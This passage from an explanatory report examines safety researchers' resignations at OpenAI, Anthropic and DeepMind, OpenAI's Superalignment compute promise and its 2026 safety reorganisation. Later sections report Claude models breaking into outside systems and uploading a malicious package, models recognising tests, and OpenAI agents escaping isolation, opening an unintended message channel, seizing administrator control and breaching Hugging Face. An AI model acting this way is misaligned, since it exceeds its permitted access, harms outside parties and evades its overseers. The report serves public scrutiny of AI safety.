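OpenAI's rules don't refute Hitzig's argument, because she expected the first advertisements to follow them. She thought later ones might not, since the income would give the company a reason to relax its rules. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which she said had abandoned early promises about users' control of their data. Because OpenAI and Hitzig both expected the launch to follow the rules, we can't use it to judge which of them is right about later years. Evidence for her view would include a change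 in the published rules, such as allowing advertisements beside conversations about health, or internal targets that reward staff for making conversations longer. Outsiders are unlikely to see those targets unless a regulator or a court demands them. OpenAI's actions since she decided to leave confirm its advertising plan, but they neither show nor rule out the manipulation she feared.

Hitzig gave weaker evidence for her suggestion that OpenAI's principles might already have begun to erode. She cited press reports that the company was trying to increase its daily users. She had helped to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, so she may well have known more, but she did not say so. Readers therefore have only the press reports as evidence for this point.

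OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News. A few days earlier, its competitor Anthropic had run an advertisement attacking advertising in chatbots, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a long rebuttal. Hitzig's essay suited Anthropic, though there is no sign that she wrote it for that purpose, and the benefit to Anthropic doesn't affect whether advertising income would tempt OpenAI.

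### Sharma's letter to his colleagues

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, also announced his resignation on 9 February. In a letter he sent to colleagues and then posted on X, he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving.

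Sharma's sentence about values could describe very different events. Anthropic might have released a model against his team's advice or cut the time for testing, or Sharma might have found it hard to live up to his own beliefs. Someone with the minutes and test reports could check a complaint about a particular release, but Sharma named no release, date or decision, so neither Anthropic nor his colleagues have anything specific to confirm or rebut. He also described a peril wider than one company, writing of several connected crises that included AI and biological weapons.

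His position gave him a good view of how Anthropic weighed safety against its other aims, and the colleagues he was writing to may have known exactly what he meant. He could have been vague because of confidentiality, a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise an employer) or tact. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly. That corrects some headlines about him but doesn't address what he wrote about values.

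The letter is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's conduct, but it may be a reason for a journalist or board member to ask him, or the people who worked for him, what he had seen.

### What Coxon reported and what he predicted

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to the model GPT-4o, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. In a thread on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. He used "self-improving" to mean AI that does the research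 needed to build its own successors.

In his thread, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than they do to the press. He also distinguished between his two employers. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but felt they had to develop the technology first because any rival would be less careful. Coxon could report what colleagues had told him, but he could not know what most employees at either company believed, and he didn't identify the people who had confided in him.

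He also forecast that systems able to hack anything and transform whole fields overnight would soon arrive. Three years of pretraining work would help someone judge how fast models are improving, but would help much less in judging whether a highly capable system would turn on people, or whether people could stop it. He had moved into safety research only a week before resigning. He had been at Anthropic for four months, so he probably took little of its institutional memory with him.

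In interviews he narrowed the accusation. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners." *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), which draws on his interviews with other outlets, reports that he considers Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and does not think today's AI threatens civilisation.

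This is hard to reconcile with his statement that neither company is acting responsibly. He most likely considers it irresponsible to take part in the race at all, however carefully a company does it. If so, the accusation is a moral judgement on a strategy that Anthropic openly follows, and no leaked document would prove or disprove it. Mills's headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, which usually means someone who discloses hidden wrongdoing, but Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

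He did make one technical observation that others can check, telling Mills that models know when researchers are testing them and think about it. Anthropic had reported the same thing in its 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test, which would make a good result less reassuring.

### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

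Support from people still employed at Anthropic probably made Coxon's thread harder to dismiss as one man's opinion. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to do so.

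Samuel Marks, who leads another safety research team at Anthropic, posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. He said existing methods can nudge AI systems towards better behavior but cannot reliably align them. He wrote that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

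The table sets Coxon's main statements beside the support that does not come from him.

| Coxon's statement | Type of claim | Support from others | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of belief | Hubinger states a similar fear as his own; Marks attributes one to developers generally | How many share it, and whether they accept the date |
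| Senior people say more in private than in public | Report of private conversations | Marks says concern rises with seniority | Who said what |
| Anthropic's staff continue because they expect rivals to be less careful | Report of motive | Marks gives this reason, together with commercial incentives | Which reason weighs more |
| OpenAI's staff have not absorbed the stakes | Judgement of colleagues | None from Hubinger or Marks, who work elsewhere | Whether it is true of most staff |
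| Pressure to race will make companies cut corners | Forecast of conduct | None yet at Anthropic, on Coxon's own account | Whether it will happen |
| Superhuman systems will arrive soon | Forecast of technology | Others in the field expect it too | Whether and when |

The claim about belief is well supported. Hubinger was describing his own view, and he and Marks still worked at the company they were discussing. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan deserves more weight than anything in Coxon's thread, because it concerns work he is responsible for. It was also awkward for his employer, which was preparing to go public.

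Their agreement adds much less to the forecast. The three men worked at the same company, saw much of the same evidence and probably knew the same arguments, so their fears are not three independent pieces of evidence. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to calculate a rate from. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate or the laboratories slow down together, according to The Free Press Journal. Since people with similar access can arrive at such different figures, access evidently doesn't determine the estimate.

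The dates differ too, as The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and Hubinger of the next ten years. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same in every year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4%. Hubinger might put it lower, because he considers today's models low risk and worries about later ones that improve themselves. Coxon gave no probability, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but Hubinger's figure doesn't confirm Coxon's date.

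Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that humans lost control of the systems. The fear therefore extends beyond Anthropic, although the survey predates ChatGPT and its question had no ten-year limit. In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signatures and Lichtenberg more than 1,100. The signatories did not necessarily expect extinction by 2030, or at all.

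Marks was partly wrong when he wrote that AI systems from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. OpenAI's models did get past isolation controls before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, but Anthropic's test environments were not secure to begin with. According to Gonzales's summary of Anthropic's assessment, Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents during security exercises that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

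Anthropic's assessment is still better evidence for concern than any of the resignation statements, because it describes particular events. In one of them, a model uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then installed. Anthropic first said its models seemed to believe the targets were part of the exercise, but later withdrew this as too strong after finding that the models had discounted or misread signs that they were on the real internet. It searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other incidents that were as serious. Although the assessment is the company's own, a company has little reason to exaggerate a failure of this kind.

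Gonzales also cites an outside assessment of the companies' preparations, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026. It gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest mark awarded, and OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for existential safety, which fits Hubinger's admission. The institute campaigns on existential risk and chose the criteria, so its marks don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

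### The companies' replies and the charge of marketing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to The Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and it has argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. In the reply that Gonzales relays, it did not dispute what Coxon said its staff believe. Anthropic had also recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Coxon, its former employee, predicts that competition will defeat such promises, a disagreement that later events can test.

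Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, a long-standing suspicion about such warnings. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that favours established companies. The article calls the warnings vague and impossible to validate, but still urges readers to take them seriously because these employees see models before the public does. That early access is a good reason to ask them for specifics, but a weaker reason to accept a forecast that lacks them.

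Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher, who wrote that if Anthropic believes in the risk, it should appear in the company's S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material risk that an S-1 leaves out, so a statement there has more serious legal consequences than a post on X. But lawyers also list remote risks as a precaution, so a paragraph on extinction would show that Anthropic is consistent without showing that extinction is likely.

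In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport disputes the forecast itself. In his view, Hubinger's fear concerns one narrow kind of system, in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries out whatever the model outputs. The program has hacking tools, few checks on its actions and no human supervision for days. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, because the abilities of language models are too uneven. He still expects them to cause serious harm, and he thinks the companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue.

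His description of the mechanism is useful because it replaces a general fear with four things a company can change: the tools, the missing safeguards, the missing checks and the lack of supervision. But his doubts about superintelligence are no easier to check than Hubinger's expectations. He may also underestimate how hard it would be to stop, since customers want agents that can work unsupervised for long periods.

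Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* makes the obvious reply to Coxon's broadest claim, that no other human activity is as dangerous, by mentioning greenhouse-gas emissions and a war involving the owner of the largest nuclear arsenal. Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon doesn't tell people what to do, though Coxon did make proposals for companies and governments. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* and Gonzales report that he wanted American laboratories to agree on limits to AI that improves itself, with international agreements to follow, and thought that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

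### Chughtai, and the question of who speaks

The week after Coxon's thread, Bilal Chughtai wrote on LinkedIn that he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on making future, more general AI systems safe. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that capabilities are improving much faster than alignment research. He called the current understanding of how to train systems whose goals match people's "extremely rudimentary". He had first-hand knowledge of this field, and his assessment agrees with Hubinger's. It is also somewhat more independent than the support from Coxon's colleagues, because he worked at a different company.

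Chughtai called for companies to coordinate and end what he called a "manic race". In the passages quoted, he did not accuse DeepMind of any particular failure. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had just endorsed an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing the development of AI. Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction, though the details needed work. He was not replying to Chughtai, but the two evidently agree that the industry needs more coordination. They differ on whether to keep building in the meantime. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reports that Alex Turner, another former DeepMind employee, says he left in June over similar concerns.

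These statements are a poor sample of opinion inside the laboratories. People who leave for a rival that pays better, or who think the danger is exaggerated, have little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it. The people who stay are no better a sample, because some of the most worried will have resigned, while others may have joined Anthropic because they were worried. Coxon says he chose the company for its reputation on safety. Four or five public resignations therefore can't show whether concern is typical or growing. An anonymous survey of current staff, repeated each year, would be far more informative.

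Lichtenberg puts the views of Coxon's post at more than 100 million, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised its safety culture. Sharma's post reached about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon was less senior than either of them. Lichtenberg suggests that growing hostility to data centres had made the public more receptive to Coxon's message. He also mentions the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so the number of views is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

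Only Coxon's financial sacrifice is documented in any detail, and even he gave no sum. He told Mills that Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and he left after four. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That is fair, and it makes the marketing theory less plausible for him than for someone who holds Anthropic shares. But he kept his OpenAI shares, so he could still profit if talk of catastrophe makes AI companies look more valuable, as the critics say, or lose money if it leads to the restrictions he is asking for.

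Coxon's lost shares are evidence that he meant what he said. Lemoine, who lost his job over LaMDA, also appears to have been sincere, but his sincerity didn't make the transcript more informative. There are no comparable details of what Hitzig, Sharma and Chughtai gave up by leaving, and the lack of detail shouldn't count for or against their claims.

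## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. His claim is easier to check than Sharma's remark about values or Coxon's forecasts, because ten months earlier OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem his team was working on.

### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, would lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist.

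Developers align today's models partly by having people judge their answers and then training the models to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. In 2026, Marks described a similar plan at Anthropic.

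The team first needed reasons to trust the automated researcher. It planned to use AI systems to help people assess other AI systems' work, and to study how a model trained on tasks people could check would behave on tasks they couldn't. It would also automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. To test these methods, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them.

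AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) mentions a post in which Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. The new team therefore had much of the company's expertise in alignment.

### What 20% could mean

In its announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence. A summary at the top gave four years as the time for solving the problem, but did not apply that period to the 20%.

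Journalists disagreed about what the 20% was a share of. The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute OpenAI would secure over the next four years, whereas The Decoder wrote "today's secured computing power" and Fortune (2024) referred to existing resources. The words "to date" suggest it was a share of the compute OpenAI already had.

It is less clear when the team was due to receive the computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

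The table uses invented figures to show how much these readings differ. In this example, OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
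| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The last row is hard to reconcile with "to date", but even without it, a team expecting 20 units in its first year could have received one.

OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than specifically to the Superalignment team. It called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many others to contribute, so it could arguably count the compute they used towards the 20%.

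### The refused requests

Leike wrote on X on 17 May 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

Kahn's article, published four days later, draws on half a dozen anonymous sources. They said OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. According to the sources, the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

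This corroborates Leike's account well, since it adds a procedure and names that he had not given. But the sources all knew the team's work, and some may have belonged to it, so they could share his grievance. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk for anyone who criticised the company. OpenAI's budget records would be better evidence than these recollections.

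According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team received about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that is right, OpenAI fell well short of its promise under the first two readings in the table, but not under the third. The evidence that the team got far less than a fifth is therefore stronger than the evidence that OpenAI broke its literal promise. Still, if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have told the team so when it refused the requests.

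OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike on X. In the passages Kahn quotes, they thanked him and did not dispute his claims about compute. They argued for rigorous testing of models under development, with less weight on theoretical work about how to make future models safe. This is a disagreement about research priorities. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or that researchers can learn little about it in advance, could refuse the requests without being careless about safety.

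### Sutskever's influence

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman and told him the news, but after the staff rebelled, he said he regretted it. Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Kahn's sources say he had no access to the team's work in those months and no part in directing it.

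They also say that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Losing that influence is a different problem from the forgotten thresholds and misleading tests that a successor might inherit. Leike presumably knew as well as Sutskever what the team needed, but a handover document could not have given him a co-founder's standing.

Five sources said the team's problems getting compute worsened after the fight over Altman, which fits the idea that the team lost compute because Sutskever lost influence. One source disagreed and said the team had been short from the start, which would mean Sutskever had not been able to protect it even while he was there. Both accounts could be partly true, since a shortage in July could have worsened in December. On either account, the shortage helps explain Leike's resignation and can't be a result of it, because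 it came first.

After both leaders left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reported that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. This could help, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can learn about problems earlier. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can complain when the company cuts that budget. Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

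### What former leaders said under oath

Two of the people involved later testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, who accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

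*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's recorded testimony that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

Murati's account supports Leike's general complaint about safety processes, because it describes a specific attempt to avoid one. Neither statement concerns the team's compute. The testimony carries more weight than a post on X because lying under oath is a crime, but both witnesses had left to found competing companies. According to Kahn, Murati had also taken part in the decisions to refuse the team's requests.

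KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't show whether Leike was right. Before the jurors arrived, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

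### Kokotajlo's count

OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance there from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He told Vox he left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. In August 2024 he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 were left.

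*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives the count without listing the 30 or explaining how Kokotajlo chose them. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier and still had friends working on AGI safety there, so he may have relied partly on them for the later departures. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo makes 11, not far from the 14 his figures imply. The total is therefore plausible, but it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety, which is unclear.

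An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the figures.

A loss of 14 people out of 30 is about 47%, and Kokotajlo said it happened steadily during 2024. Based on SignalFire's retention data, OpenAI as a whole lost about 18% of recent hires a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about four people in eight months. The comparison is rough because SignalFire followed people only through their first two years, but ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

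OpenAI was also growing quickly, from 770 staff in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. If Kokotajlo's figures are about right, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4% of the company to 1%. Obsolete also gives Goldman's "nearly half" as "more than half", so Goldman's original is the better source for that count.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he acknowledged he could not speak for all of them. Some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

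Goldman cites several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought concern about AGI was overblown. If they are right, OpenAI lost less than the number of departures suggests. But Goldman also points out that some of the best methods for controlling existing models came from people who were worried about future ones. Losing such people could also make today's products less safe.

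### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced his resignation in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He thought OpenAI's leaders would agree, and he treated whether they were all on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

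OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team at the same time. The team's economic research group moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage told colleagues he was working with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. He also said he had already told executives and the board a good deal about what he thought the company lacked. This was a much better handover than the Superalignment team got from Sutskever, who had been cut off from its work for half a year. It still depended on the new teams wanting the projects, and OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety staff in later years.

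Brundage left partly because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped to write OpenAI's. Kokotajlo had complained more sharply of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was published. Brundage left on good terms and OpenAI offered to support his later work, so he had little reason to invent a complaint. His account makes Kokotajlo's more credible, at least in its claim that safety researchers found OpenAI's restrictions hard to work under.

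### Where the knowledge went

The team's best-known publication, from December 2023, tested whether a weak model could supervise a much stronger one, as people would have to do with a superhuman system. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years before GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model and, with an added technique, came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Kahn's source said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

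At least five of that paper's 12 authors had left OpenAI by August 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. The paper is public, but these five would also have known which versions of the experiment had failed and which results they trusted least.

In June 2024, after disbanding the team, OpenAI published a method for finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4 and a study of a model that helps people find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Leike is an author of both papers, and both fit the July 2023 plan. OpenAI must have done much of the work before he left, so the papers are evidence that it was willing to publish the results, but not that it kept funding the research.

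Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued to work on supervising stronger models. Schulman followed in August. Sutskever started the company Safe Superintelligence, and Brundage planned to do policy research at a non-profit. In a 2025 article, Obsolete reports that Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and later joined Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab. Schulman moved there from Anthropic in February 2025.

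These moves probably spread some safety knowledge across the industry. A researcher who knows how to test whether a weak model can supervise a strong one can do that at any laboratory with suitable models, and Anthropic gained people who had spent months on the problem. OpenAI had said that helping to make other companies' models safe was an important part of the team's work. When a company restricts publication, a move may also be one of the few ways anyone else can benefit from a researcher's general skill.

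But the moves did not replace what OpenAI lost. Knowledge of OpenAI's thresholds and tests is of little use at Anthropic, and Sutskever could not take his influence over OpenAI's budget with him. OpenAI still needed the researchers it lost, because it went on training some of the most capable models in the world. An industry can keep the same number of safety researchers and still become less safe if they leave the laboratory where the risk is greatest.

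Obsolete describes another drawback of leaving in public. A resignation like Leike's puts pressure on a company to change, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from applying. Little is lost if the company's leaders would never have listened to them, but they could have made a difference if the leaders were open to persuasion. Brundage may have had this concern in mind when he told his colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission and that they had a duty to speak up.

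None of these accounts links a failure in an OpenAI model to the departures of 2024. The best-documented harm is research that the Superalignment team wanted to do but couldn't for lack of compute, and that shortage began while the team still existed. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff had trouble keeping track of its commitments. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". If the compute pledge covers four years, it runs until July 2027, but the team with the most reason to ask about it no longer exists.

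## OpenAI's safety reorganisation and the Hugging Face incident, 2026

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff after the departures of 2024. In July 2026 it merged its safety and research teams, and several senior safety people left around that time. Also in July, it learned that its own models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI has published a chronology of what its staff noticed and when, so outsiders can compare it with the dates of the departures before assuming that the departures caused the incident.

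### Changes in the safety leadership

In late 2023 OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to assess whether its most capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for these abilities and requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses one.

Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company moved him to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to work on healthcare at OpenAI. The company said then that it had divided preparedness work among several teams and put its governance under the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose rotating chair was then Sandhini Agarwal. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. According to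 The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), he ran it for about five months and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself.

All three men stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the role, so their successors could still ask them questions. But a team with three heads in under three years has to explain its methods to a new head about once a year.

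In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the seven employees moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". When Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, he was arranging to pass some of his AGI Readiness team's projects to Achiam, and any that were transferred would have had to move again when Achiam's team closed 16 months later.

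Wired reported in November 2025 that Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, would leave at the end of the year.

Johannes Heidecke's exit was probably the most serious loss of the summer. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and run safety systems since 2024, and his work included testing models for dangerous abilities. Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that he was leaving. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who holds the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job as interim head. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* notes that Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before, which should have limited the loss.

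Agarwal also left in July. By mid-August Achiam had left, as had the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year in the job. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists these exits with those of the chief revenue officer and other executives. One of its anonymous sources called the wider turnover a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but did not say that these safety staff had performed badly.

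### What staff noticed before the breach

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing reached outside computer systems without permission. These included systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes three occasions when staff saw part of the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face.

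Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet when it should not have been able to, and exchanging messages with other agents in a way nobody had intended. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found agents using the improvised message channel, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

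After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and applied fixes over two days. But the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know at the time that the agents had a message channel, or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had internet access again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

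Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence on 20 July that its agents had probably done it.

| Date | Safety staffing | Incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Candela replaces Mądry at Preparedness | |
| Spring 2025 | Candela steps down, and several teams share the work | |
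| End of 2025 | Vallone's planned departure | |
| February 2026 | Scandinaro takes over Preparedness; Mission Alignment closes | |
| About 26 May | | A team notices unauthorised activity |
| 27 June | | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | | Responders find a serious compromise, but leaders lack the full picture |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 9–10 July | First reports of senior safety exits and of the merger under Glaese | Agents have been back on the internet since 8 July |
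| 11–13 July | | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI identifies its agents and tells the public |
| Late July | Preparedness disbanded, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies it | |
| Mid-August | Reports that Bakalar and Achiam have gone | |

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." The headline of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that. An earlier response might have stopped the agents, or it might have closed one route and left another open, as the fixes of 5 and 6 July did. The article also says OpenAI knew about the problem in late May, but only one team knew, and much of what went wrong later happened because the rest of the company did not.

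### Could staffing changes explain the missed signals?

The July departures came too late to have affected how OpenAI handled the three signals. The earliest report of one, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026), stated on 9 July that one of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. By 9 July, OpenAI had missed all three signals and restarted its tests.

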